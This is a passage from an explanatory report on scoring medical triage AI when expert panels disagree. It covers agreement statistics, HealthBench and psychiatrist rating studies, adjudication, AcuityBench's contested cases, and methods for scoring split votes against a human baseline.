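The tests described so far score the triage assistant against one doctor's answer, but another doctor might have given a different one. Five doctors assigned three different levels of urgency to the 41-year-old's message about chest tightness that lasted a minute during an argument. Before the hospital decides how to use such a case, it needs to know why the doctors disagreed, because asking the patient one more question resolves some disagreements, while others will never be resolved.

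### Six reasons for a split panel

| Reason | How it could arise here | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A doctor misses the words "lasted a minute" | A second look |
| Missing information | The message doesn't mention smoking or earlier heart trouble | Asking the patient |
| Ambiguous wording | One doctor thinks "emergency department" includes a walk-in clinic | Clearer definitions of the four levels |
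| Unsettled knowledge | Doctors read thin evidence on brief, stress-related chest tightness differently | Further research |
| Different thresholds for acting | Two doctors put the risk at 2%, but only one finds that high enough for the emergency department | A hospital policy, which settles the label but may not change anyone's mind |
| Different professional values | One doctor wants to spare an anxious patient needless tests, while another thinks software should never reassure anyone about chest pain | Possibly nothing, so the hospital has to choose |

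A doctor's threshold depends on how they weigh the two mistakes. If a doctor considers a missed heart attack k times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the emergency department, the trip is the better choice whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1/(1 + k). With k = 99 the threshold is 1%, and with k = 19 it is 5%. Two doctors with these thresholds who agree that the chance is 2% will give different advice without either being wrong about the facts.

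The hospital can often find the reason by going back to the doctors:

1. Show each doctor the message again some weeks later, without their earlier answer. A changed answer suggests a slip or a judgement that was never firm.
2. Add the missing facts, for example that the patient doesn't smoke and has no history of heart disease, and see whether the answers converge.
3. Ask what each doctor takes the four levels to mean.
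4. Ask each doctor how likely a heart problem is. Different numbers suggest that they read the evidence differently. The same number with different advice suggests different thresholds or values, and an interview can help tell these two apart.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They classify the sources of labelling problems slightly differently but also conclude that problems that look identical in the finished labels often need different fixes. For example, more training for the doctors won't help if the patient's message left out the decisive fact.

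### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the others. If two doctors each independently picked 95% of messages at random and called them routine, they would agree on about 90% of all messages.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer, then

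κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two doctors sort 1,000 messages into emergencies and others. Each flags 90% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 10% of the other messages, and their mistakes are independent. The table compares a set in which half the messages are emergencies with one in which 5% are.

| | Half are emergencies | 5% are emergencies |
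|---|---|---|
| Both doctors flag it | 410 | 50 |
| Only doctor A flags it | 90 | 90 |
| Only doctor B flags it | 90 | 90 |
| Neither flags it | 410 | 770 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 75.9% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |

In the right-hand column, each doctor flags 140 messages, or 14%, so chance agreement is 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.759, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.759)/(1 − 0.759) = 0.25. The doctors are as good as before, and kappa has fallen only because emergencies are rare.

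The low kappa still reflects real disagreement. Of the 230 messages that at least one doctor flagged, the doctors agreed on only 50, which is a problem for anyone who wants a reliable list of emergencies. A hospital should not compare kappas from sets with different mixes of cases, because an enriched sample will usually give a higher kappa than the ordinary inbox, even with the same doctors.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, and it copes with missing ratings. It compares the disagreement observed within cases, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled among all the cases, Dₑ:

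α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

On an ordered scale, the agreement statistic can give more weight to larger disagreements, so that a disagreement between "home care" and "emergency department" counts more than a disagreement of one level. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.67 are too low to support conclusions, and values of 0.80 or more are good.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being scored:

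ICC = variance between items / total variance

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences in quality between the answers. The rest comes from the raters and from chance. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the material being rated. If the true quality of a set of answers has a variance of 1, and the raters and chance add a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the same raters score more similar answers, with a true variance of 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.2.

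All four numbers measure agreement, which can be high because raters share a mistake. Harvey and colleagues warn that raters may all misread an instruction in the same way, producing excellent agreement on labels that don't mean what the tester intended.

### What disagreement proves without an answer key

Disagreement between experts can show the minimum number of mistakes they made, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two doctors label 100 messages and differ on 30. If every message has exactly one right answer, at least one doctor is wrong on each of those 30, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes, and one of them must have made at least 15.

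The same counting works for larger panels. On the chest-tightness message, the votes split two, two and one, so at most two of the five doctors can be right and at least three must be wrong. Adding up these minimum errors over all the cases and dividing by the number of doctors gives an average, and at least one doctor must have made at least that many mistakes.

Agreement gives no such guarantee, because the two doctors may be right on all 70 messages where they agree, or wrong on every one. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a general method on this asymmetry in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. He argues that researchers who publish an answer key made by disagreeing experts should also report how accurate those experts could have been, given how they disagreed. That would be more informative than the usual "our experts agreed 80% of the time", which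 for two experts means that at least one of them was wrong on 10% or more of the cases.

The argument depends on there being one right answer. If the doctors differ in their thresholds or values, the count shows only that they cannot all match whichever answer the hospital adopts.

### 29,511 cases from HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical chatbots. In each case, physicians read a conversation and a chatbot's reply, and each decides whether the reply meets one written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

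Physicians decided that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.38. If each case has one right answer, physicians were wrong at least 11% of the time on average.

Borgohain and Mariathas then examined what explains the variation in the physicians' yes-or-no labels. The criterion being applied explained 15.8% of the variation and the physician's identity explained 2.4%, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either.

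Because the statistical model had no term for the individual case, that 81.8% combines disagreement between physicians with real differences between good and bad replies, on which physicians may agree perfectly. The figures allow a rough estimate of each. If pairs of physicians disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within a case averages half of that, or 0.11, against a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement on the same case therefore makes up about 60% of the total variation, and real differences between replies probably account for about a quarter of the 81.8%.

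The most useful finding concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which covered 8,526 of the cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

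This supports asking the patient another question before declaring a case contested. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain. Medical specialty and the wording of the criteria explained little, and a numerical representation of the text could not predict disagreement at all.

The result for medical ambiguity also covers only how physicians graded replies, not how they treated patients. Two doctors may agree that a reply was right to admit uncertainty and still disagree about what the patient should do. A triage panel has to choose a level of urgency, so unsettled medical knowledge could lead to more disagreement there than among physicians grading replies.

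No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent. The share could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, presented at the FAccT conference in June, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) put more weight on values. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together in a 90-minute session, then rated 360 answers from four language models to invented mental health messages. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

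The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on which quality of the answer was being rated. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The ICC was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of an AI. Raters disagreed more on answers about suicide (an average deviation of 0.60 points) and self-harm (0.57) than on most other topics, such as attention-deficit disorder (0.46). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the category with the most disagreement, although in their results raters disagreed slightly more on answers about hallucinations.

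An average deviation of about half a point on a five-point scale seems fairly small. The ICCs are probably low partly because the answers were similar in quality. On severity of harm, for example, one psychiatrist's scores averaged 4.73 out of 5, which leaves little variation for the other psychiatrists' scores to match.

That explanation doesn't account for the scores for boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored 4. Alpha for this quality was −0.20, which is below the level expected by chance. A steady gap between raters can make alpha negative because the raters differ on every answer, whereas randomly shuffled scores would sometimes pair two similar ones.

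In interviews, Expert C said an answer earned a high score for boundaries only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Overall, Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. A cold but harmless answer could satisfy Expert A but not Expert B. These disagreements come from different values, so having the experts review their scores would not resolve them.

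### How far the two studies conflict

In HealthBench, judgments hardly depended on which physician made them, while the psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries differed by as much as 1.69 points. Some of this contrast comes from the tasks, because a yes-or-no decision on one written criterion leaves less room for a personal standard than a score from 1 to 5 for a broad quality.

HealthBench also doesn't rule out a role for values. The 2.4% reflects only how strict or lenient each physician is overall. If a physician is strict about emergencies and relaxed about everything else, most of that pattern is counted as unexplained. Missing information contributed to disagreement among the psychiatrists too. Expert B described having to picture the person receiving the answer, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

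Jafari and colleagues doubt that better instructions or more calibration would help much, but another study of suicide safety suggests that they can. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians judge 90 simulated conversations using VERA-MH, a set of criteria for chatbot safety. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, using a form that broke the judgement into 30 defined items. Alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating 74.7% of the time. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that in an earlier round with limited training, clinicians matched on only 36% to 48% of ratings, depending on the dimension.

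It is unclear how much of that improvement would carry over to other clinicians. All six raters worked for Spring Health, the company behind the criteria, and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so they may have learned the company's way of rating. That kind of improvement may be good enough for a hospital that wants its staff to apply its own policy consistently, but it doesn't show that psychiatrists elsewhere would accept the policy.

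A panel of three can show that qualified people given the same instructions may still disagree for considered reasons, but it can't show how common each view is. Jafari and colleagues report a narrow 95% interval for the overall ICC, 0.245 to 0.293, but this reflects uncertainty about the answers, not about the choice of psychiatrists. Because only one panel member represents each outlook, the study also can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. The researchers call the result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

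### Safety experts and the public

Outside medicine, people also disagree about what a chatbot may say. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A pool of 123 US raters, recruited for a mix of ages and ethnic backgrounds, answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. If a rater answered yes to any question, the researchers recorded that rater's verdict on the conversation as unsafe. In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations.

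The experts' label differed from the public raters' majority label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. The experts write the guidelines for this kind of work, so they may have noticed violations that the public raters missed, or may have held the chatbot to a stricter standard.

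A tester should choose labels based on what the system is for. A filter that enforces a company's rules should match the judgments of people who know those rules. For a filter meant to predict what users will find harmful, the experts' label would be wrong for many of the 30%.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Some check like this is necessary, but a slightly looser rule, against giving nearly every item the same label, would have removed the psychiatrist who gave 92% of answers a 2 and turned out to have a clear reason. A hospital should ask a doctor with unusual answers to explain them before deleting any.

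### For and against adjudication

When experts on a panel disagree, the usual response is adjudication, in which a senior expert or a discussion settles the answer. This works well when the disagreement comes from a slip. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist used the same patient records to review the questions on which two annotators had failed to agree. The haematologist also recorded whether each disagreement came from an error or omission that would not alter a clinical decision, from substantively different clinical conclusions, or from an ambiguous question or record. This gave each disputed question a usable label and a reason for the original disagreement.

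The haematologist could also decline to answer a question, and the researchers then excluded it. This is better than forcing a guess, but it makes the test easier than real use, where systems still receive unanswerable questions.

Jafari and colleagues object that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer for discussion to uncover. To agree on the boundaries scores, Expert A or Expert C would have to give up a defensible view of what an AI should tell people. Prolonged discussion might produce agreement, but the label would then partly reflect who was more persuasive or senior. Averaging has a similar problem, because it turns a 4 and a 2 into a 3, which neither psychiatrist thinks is right.

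Adjudicators also disagree with each other. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes a project to find errors in medical text. Two adjudicators reviewed some of the same passages, and their agreement was low enough that the researchers recommend treating an adjudicator's verdict as one more view of the data.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had panels of two specialists agree on diagnoses for 300 patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. To check these diagnoses, the most senior panels then reconsidered 20 cases on which the original panels and the AI models disagreed most. Judged against the senior panels' diagnoses, nine of the ten models had a higher average score than the original panels, though the difference was statistically clear for only two.

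So a consensus between two specialists can be a poor answer key for the hardest cases. The senior panels' decisions aren't a neutral standard either, because those panels saw the diagnoses from the models and the first panels before deciding and may have been swayed by them. Since the researchers picked the 20 most disputed cases, the result is weak evidence about the other 280.

Adjudication is worth the effort when the disagreement comes from a slip, a missing fact or an unclear definition. If doctors still differ after that, the hospital can choose a policy, but it should record the label as a policy and keep the original answers. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) had two oncologists independently judge 50 lung cancer cases and kept their disagreements as data. Keeping the original answers also lets evaluators score an assistant against the whole divided panel later.

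### When experts agree and are wrong

For some cases, a later test gives an answer that doesn't depend on the panel. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of skin lesions. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue, had confirmed most of the diagnoses whose source the researchers could trace. The researchers trained five kinds of image-recognition network and found 823 photographs that all five got wrong. If the networks' errors had been independent, all five would have got about three photographs wrong at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the 823 photographs and 80 that every network had got right.

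| | Difficult images | Easy images |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that matched the label | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Kappa with the label | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Kappa among the dermatologists | 0.275 | 0.456 |

The last row uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. On the difficult images, the dermatologists agreed with each other more than with the correct diagnoses, which suggests that they shared some of their mistakes. The majority diagnosed 18 of 58 difficult melanomas as ordinary moles. A tester who relied on the majority would have marked a system wrong for recognizing those 18 cancers.

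These results come from images selected because networks failed on them, so they don't show how often dermatologists err in practice. Some of the photographs were blurred, and in a clinic a doctor can also feel the lesion and ask about its history. Biopsy diagnoses can also be wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall and 48% for atypia.

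A hospital can look for similar evidence in its own records. If a blood test later confirms that the 41-year-old was having a heart attack, a panel that unanimously advised waiting weeks would have reason to reconsider. But the test establishes only the diagnosis, and the right advice also depends on how likely a heart attack was, given the message, and how much risk the hospital will accept.

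## Building and scoring a set of contested cases

The doctors will still disagree about some messages after the hospital has dealt with slips, missing facts and unclear definitions. To test the assistant on these cases, the hospital has to find enough of them and decide how to score an answer when no single label is right. *AcuityBench*, published in May 2026, is a useful example because it separates contested cases from clear ones by a fixed rule.

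### How AcuityBench sorts its cases

Linzmayer and colleagues began with 998 cases from their five sources. They kept the original label for 247 whose labels already matched the four-level scale. They dropped 76, most of them too vague to judge (one consisted only of "infant crying 2 hours"), and gave the other 675 to a panel of 20 emergency physicians. The procedure was as follows:

1. Five physicians rate each case without seeing one another's answers.
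2. Each picks one of the four levels or, if two neighboring levels both seem reasonable, a boundary label that covers both.
3. A physician who cannot judge the case votes to remove it. Three such votes exclude the case, which happened eight times.
4. For each pair of physicians, the researchers count how many levels apart the two answers are and square the number. A boundary label counts as either of its levels, whichever is closer.
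5. If the average over all pairs is above 0.75, the case goes into the contested set.

This produced 217 contested cases (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04) and 450 consensus cases (alpha of 0.86). Adding the 247 cases with existing labels brings the consensus set to 697.

For example, the 41-year-old's message about chest tightness received two votes for the emergency department, two for 48 hours and one for weeks. Of the ten pairs of votes, two agree, six are one level apart and two are two levels apart. The average is therefore (6 × 1 + 2 × 4)/10 = 1.4, which makes the case contested under the rule.

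In another message, a patient reports that their calf has swollen after a long flight. Three doctors say to go to the emergency department and two say to see a doctor within 48 hours. Six of the ten pairs of doctors are one level apart, so the average squared gap is 0.6. Under this rule the message is a consensus case with the label "emergency department", although two of the five doctors disagreed. If four doctors had chosen the emergency department and one had chosen weeks, the average would be 1.6 and the case would be contested. Squaring the gaps gives one distant answer more weight than a near-even split between adjacent levels. That suits triage, but a hospital that wants every 3–2 split in its contested set needs a threshold below 0.6.

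Letting doctors choose boundary labels also makes the contested set smaller, leaving cases on which they hold firmer views. If the two doctors who sent the 41-year-old to the emergency department had instead marked the boundary between the emergency department and 48 hours, the average would fall from 1.4 to 0.4.

The panel never reviewed the 247 cases that already had labels. About a third of the cases it did review were contested. The share among the 247 is probably lower, because physicians had already agreed that 139 of them were emergencies, but it may not be zero. The panel is also narrow, since 17 of its 20 physicians work in urban emergency departments. Family doctors might judge cases differently, especially mild complaints.

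### Cheaper searches and their biases

At five ratings per case, the panel made 3,375 judgments to find 217 contested cases, or about 16 for each. A tester can save effort by searching for likely candidates and showing only those to doctors, but every search method favors some kinds of case:

| How the tester picks cases | What the method tends to miss or distort |
|---|---|
| A panel rates a random sample | Little, but the result reflects the panel's specialty and workplace |
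| AI systems give different answers | Cases on which the systems agree and doctors do not |
| A doctor marks the case as difficult | Cases on which each doctor is sure of a different answer |
| A second clinician changed the advice | Cases that nobody reviewed |

*OpenMTB-Audit* used disagreement between AI systems to choose 30 of the 50 lung cancer cases it showed to two oncologists. The oncologists gave different labels on 16 of the 50. Nine of those 16 were among the ten cases that the researchers had labelled as lacking critical information, so looking for missing information would also have found many of the cases the oncologists disagreed on.

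Results from Linzmayer and colleagues suggest that a search based on AI disagreement can miss most contested cases. They pooled repeated answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 91.2% of the 217 contested cases, more than half of the pooled answers named the same level. A tester who looked only for cases without such a majority would have found about 19 of the 217. A looser criterion would find more contested cases, but also more clear ones. This method is also unfair to the systems used in the search, because it selects cases on which at least one of them is likely to be wrong.

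Selection can also happen by accident. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had each judged clear enough to diagnose. The public data listed all the diagnoses for a case together, so the researchers could match diagnoses to dermatologists in only 78 cases. These 78 had more diagnoses per case and lower confidence than the rest, so the test set was harder than the collection it came from.

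A hospital can combine these methods by having a panel rate a random sample of messages to estimate how common contested ones are, then using the searches that take less work to find more.

### The coin-toss model

The simplest way to score a contested case is to take the majority answer as the reference label. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show why this misleads. Suppose a share p of experts gives the majority answer. Another expert from the same pool will then match the majority with probability p, as if tossing a biased coin. Over N such cases,

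expected accuracy = p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N)

If 60% of experts back the majority answer, an expert's expected accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for someone guessing at random on a two-way question. In a test of 100 such cases, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the guesser will do at least as well as the expert about 9% of the time. The expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80%. If 90% of experts back the majority answer, the expert's expected accuracy rises to 90% and the guesser's stays at 50%, so the two are easy to tell apart.

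With four levels of urgency, random guessing scores 25% on average. But an assistant that rules out the two implausible levels and picks randomly between the other two will average 50%.

The model makes several assumptions:

- The reference label is a majority vote, not a biopsy or another independent finding.
- A new expert sides with the majority as often as the panel members did.
- The answer to one case does not affect the answer to another.
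- The split on the panel is close to the split among all such experts.

The last assumption is unreliable for a panel of five. If 60% of all emergency doctors favor the emergency department, most members of a random panel of five will favor the other answer 32% of the time. The reference label for such a case therefore depends partly on who was picked.

The model also doesn't limit how high a machine can score. A system that has learned which answer usually gets the most votes can exceed the 60% that Elangovan and colleagues give as any classifier's expected accuracy when 60% of experts agree. It would outscore every doctor on the panel without necessarily giving better advice.

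### X-rays by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues tested the coin-toss model on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. They used the majority vote of five radiologists as the label and scored three other radiologists and four AI models against it. Averaged over nine findings, the three radiologists matched the label 63% of the time when the five had split 3–2, and 95% of the time when the five were unanimous. Both results are close to the coin-toss model's predictions.

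The results for one finding, whether the X-ray shows a medical device such as a tube, illustrate the effect on comparisons with AI:

| Panel's vote | X-rays | Three radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models are 26 points behind radiologists on the unanimous cases, but someone who tested only on the 3–2 cases would conclude that the models are nearly as good as radiologists at this task.

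The comparison for enlarged hearts is also weaker than it looks. Gemini 3 and the radiologists had almost the same overall F1 score, which combines the share of true findings caught with the share of reported findings that were correct. On the 162 unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. But only six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few images could account for the gap.

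Dermatology shows a similar pattern. Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, reports how often the right condition was among the first three diagnoses. On photographs from clinics, an AI system trailed dermatologists by 10 percentage points when a three-member panel was unanimous, and matched them when all three members disagreed with one another. On photographs taken by patients, the gap was 23 points when the panel was unanimous and 11 when all three disagreed.

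Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement among raters. This takes no extra work once a panel has rated the cases, and the scores on unanimous cases then show whether the assistant's medical knowledge is sound. It doesn't settle how to score the contested cases.

### Five ways to score a 3–2 split

The swollen-calf message got three votes for the emergency department and two for 48 hours. Evaluators can score it in several ways besides the majority vote.

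**Partial credit.** Medical schools use script concordance tests to examine judgment where experts differ. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain in *Script Concordance Tests* that the score reflects how closely an examinee's judgments match those of an expert panel. In the usual formula, an answer's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Three experts chose the emergency department, so it scores 3/3 = 1. Two chose 48 hours, which scores 2/3, and nobody chose the other two levels, which score 0.

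**Jensen–Shannon divergence.** The tester runs the assistant several times and compares the distribution of its answers, P, with the distribution of the doctors' answers, Q. If M is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no answer in common.

The **Wasserstein distance** is the average number of levels answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the assistant's answer is always "emergency department", 40% of its answers would have to move by one level, so the distance is 0.4.

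In **panel substitution**, the tester replaces each doctor in turn with the assistant and checks whether the panel's median answer changes. If the assistant's answer is "48 hours", replacing any of the three doctors who chose the emergency department turns a 3–2 vote into a 2–3 vote and changes the median.

**Averaging over plausible truths.** The tester draws many possible right answers in proportion to their probability given the votes, scores the system against each one, and averages the scores. In a simple version, the right answer is the one that most emergency doctors would choose. After a 3–2 vote, and with no prior expectation either way, the chance that most would choose the emergency department is 66%, so an assistant that gives this answer scores 0.66. If 50 doctors had voted and split 30–20, it would score about 0.92. David Stutz and colleagues developed a more elaborate version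 for skin conditions in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (2025). According to Elangovan and colleagues, Stutz's team showed that ignoring uncertainty about the right answer makes a system look better than it is.

The table compares the methods for several assistants. The last row is an assistant that says "emergency department" in three of five runs and "48 hours" in the other two:

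| Assistant's answer | Majority vote | Partial credit | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein | Swaps that change the median | Plausible truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0 of 5 | 0.66 |
| Within 48 hours | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 0.34 |
| Within weeks | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.6 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Home care | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Mixed, 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0.53 |

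For Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein, lower is better. The panel column uses each assistant's most common answer.

Only the Wasserstein distance scores home care as worse than a visit within weeks, which matters if the swelling is a blood clot. Panel substitution gives home care and 48 hours the same score, because the median doesn't depend on how far away an extreme answer is. Panel substitution also needs a human comparison, because a sixth doctor from a pool divided 60 to 40 would change the median in 24% of swaps.

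Dolphin and Knowles made that comparison by holding out each dermatologist in turn and scoring both the dermatologist and the AI models against the other two. On the strictest measure, whether the first diagnosis matched the top choice of the other two, the dermatologists scored 28.6% and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 29.1%. On the loosest, whether any diagnosis matched any of theirs, the corresponding scores were 74.4% and 68.4%. Because the dermatologists matched each other less than a third of the time on the strictest measure, the similar scores there are weak evidence of equal skill, as the coin-toss model shows.

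### What AcuityBench found

On the 527 clear cases with a single label, the 12 models picked the right level 70.6% of the time on average, and most of their mistakes were one level off. Claude Opus 4.7 did best and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, at 53.3%. The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 260 of 262 emergencies but often rated mild complaints as too urgent. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B put most cases at "24 to 48 hours", so they scored very well on cases where that was right.

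When a model's conversational reply and its choice from the four levels differed in urgency, the reply was less urgent 91% of the time. In emergencies, replies often suggested calling a doctor or going to urgent care first, and listed the signs that warrant a trip to the emergency department only later. The lower urgency improved accuracy on mild complaints, where it prevented needless alarm.

On the contested cases, no model came close to matching the physicians' spread of answers. The Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 levels and the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.25 to 0.33. Pooling the three leading models' answers reduced these to 0.74 and 0.19, but the pooled answers were still far more concentrated than the physicians' and recommended care about a third of a level more urgent on average.

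Some of this gap comes from the method. Physicians could choose a boundary label, but the models had to pick a single level. Chance also adds to the distance, because each distribution rests on only about five answers. When a case splits doctors evenly between two neighboring levels, a model with the same tendencies would still have an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.25.

A more serious problem is that the measures can rank a weak model highly. Qwen 2.5 7B missed 34.4% of clear emergencies, the worst rate of all 12 models. On the contested cases, it tied for the best Wasserstein distance and had the second-best Jensen–Shannon divergence, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on both. This is likely because a weak model's answers vary more from run to run, which resembles expert disagreement in these two measures. Panel substitution barely separated the models, since each changed the median in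 32% to 39% of swaps. A hospital that chose an assistant by how closely its answers matched the physicians' spread could end up with one of the worst at catching clear emergencies.

### Script concordance tests of language models

Partial credit has a better record of distinguishing experts from beginners. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of 155 people in which medical students averaged 51.6 points, trainee specialists 71.2 and specialists 76.7. This is evidence that questions without an agreed answer can distinguish experts from beginners. However, the researchers had cut the test from 90 questions to 70, and may have kept the questions that separated the groups best.

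Each question in such a test describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or treatment and then adds a new fact. The examinee rates how the fact changes the likelihood, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For the swollen calf, the proposed diagnosis might be a blood clot, and the new fact might be that the patient twisted an ankle the day before. Experts might reasonably answer −1 or 0.

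McCoy and colleagues tested ten language models on 750 questions of this kind. They introduced the benchmark in the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The questions come from ten datasets, nine of them newly released, according to PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The models matched junior medical students but fell short of senior trainees and experienced physicians, as ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the shortfall to overconfidence. A model that answers +2 when the panel is divided between 0 and +1 gets no credit, even though it has the direction right.

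These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current assistant would perform. The design is still useful because it tests whether a model can judge how much a new fact should change a doctor's mind, which exam questions rarely test.

Partial credit requires a panel large enough to show how experts' answers vary. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses questions in the same style, written from real emergency records, but only two physicians answered each one, and a third settled their disagreements. The two gave the same score only 52.6% of the time. With a single settled answer, a model that agrees with the overruled physician gets the same result as one whose answer neither physician gave, unless the scoring also accounts for distance from the settled answer. *ER-Reason* applies a weighted kappa to do this.

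### Scoring against a human baseline

A score of 70% on a contested set is hard to interpret until the tester knows what a qualified person would score. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a software development study by the evaluation group METR, shows how to find out. METR asked whether code changes that pass an automated test would satisfy the maintainers who run the projects. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, mixed with 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI agents.

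Maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided every score by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate scores 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated test. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the test, compared with 35 points lower before the correction.

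The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The correction also treats every rejected human change as noise, although some may have been rejected because standards have risen since the project accepted them. The human changes had an advantage too, because the people who wrote them could revise them after feedback, while the agents had one attempt.

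The agents used models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said even large gaps close quickly at the current pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The method doesn't depend on the models, and a hospital can copy it by having a few doctors from outside the panel take the same test as the assistant.

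The hospital should calculate the baseline separately for each level of agreement, because a single corrected score would depend on how many contested cases the tester put in the set. In the X-ray results for medical devices, Gemini 3 reached 93% of the radiologists' accuracy on the 3–2 cases but only 73% on the unanimous ones.

### Should an assistant match the spread of opinion?

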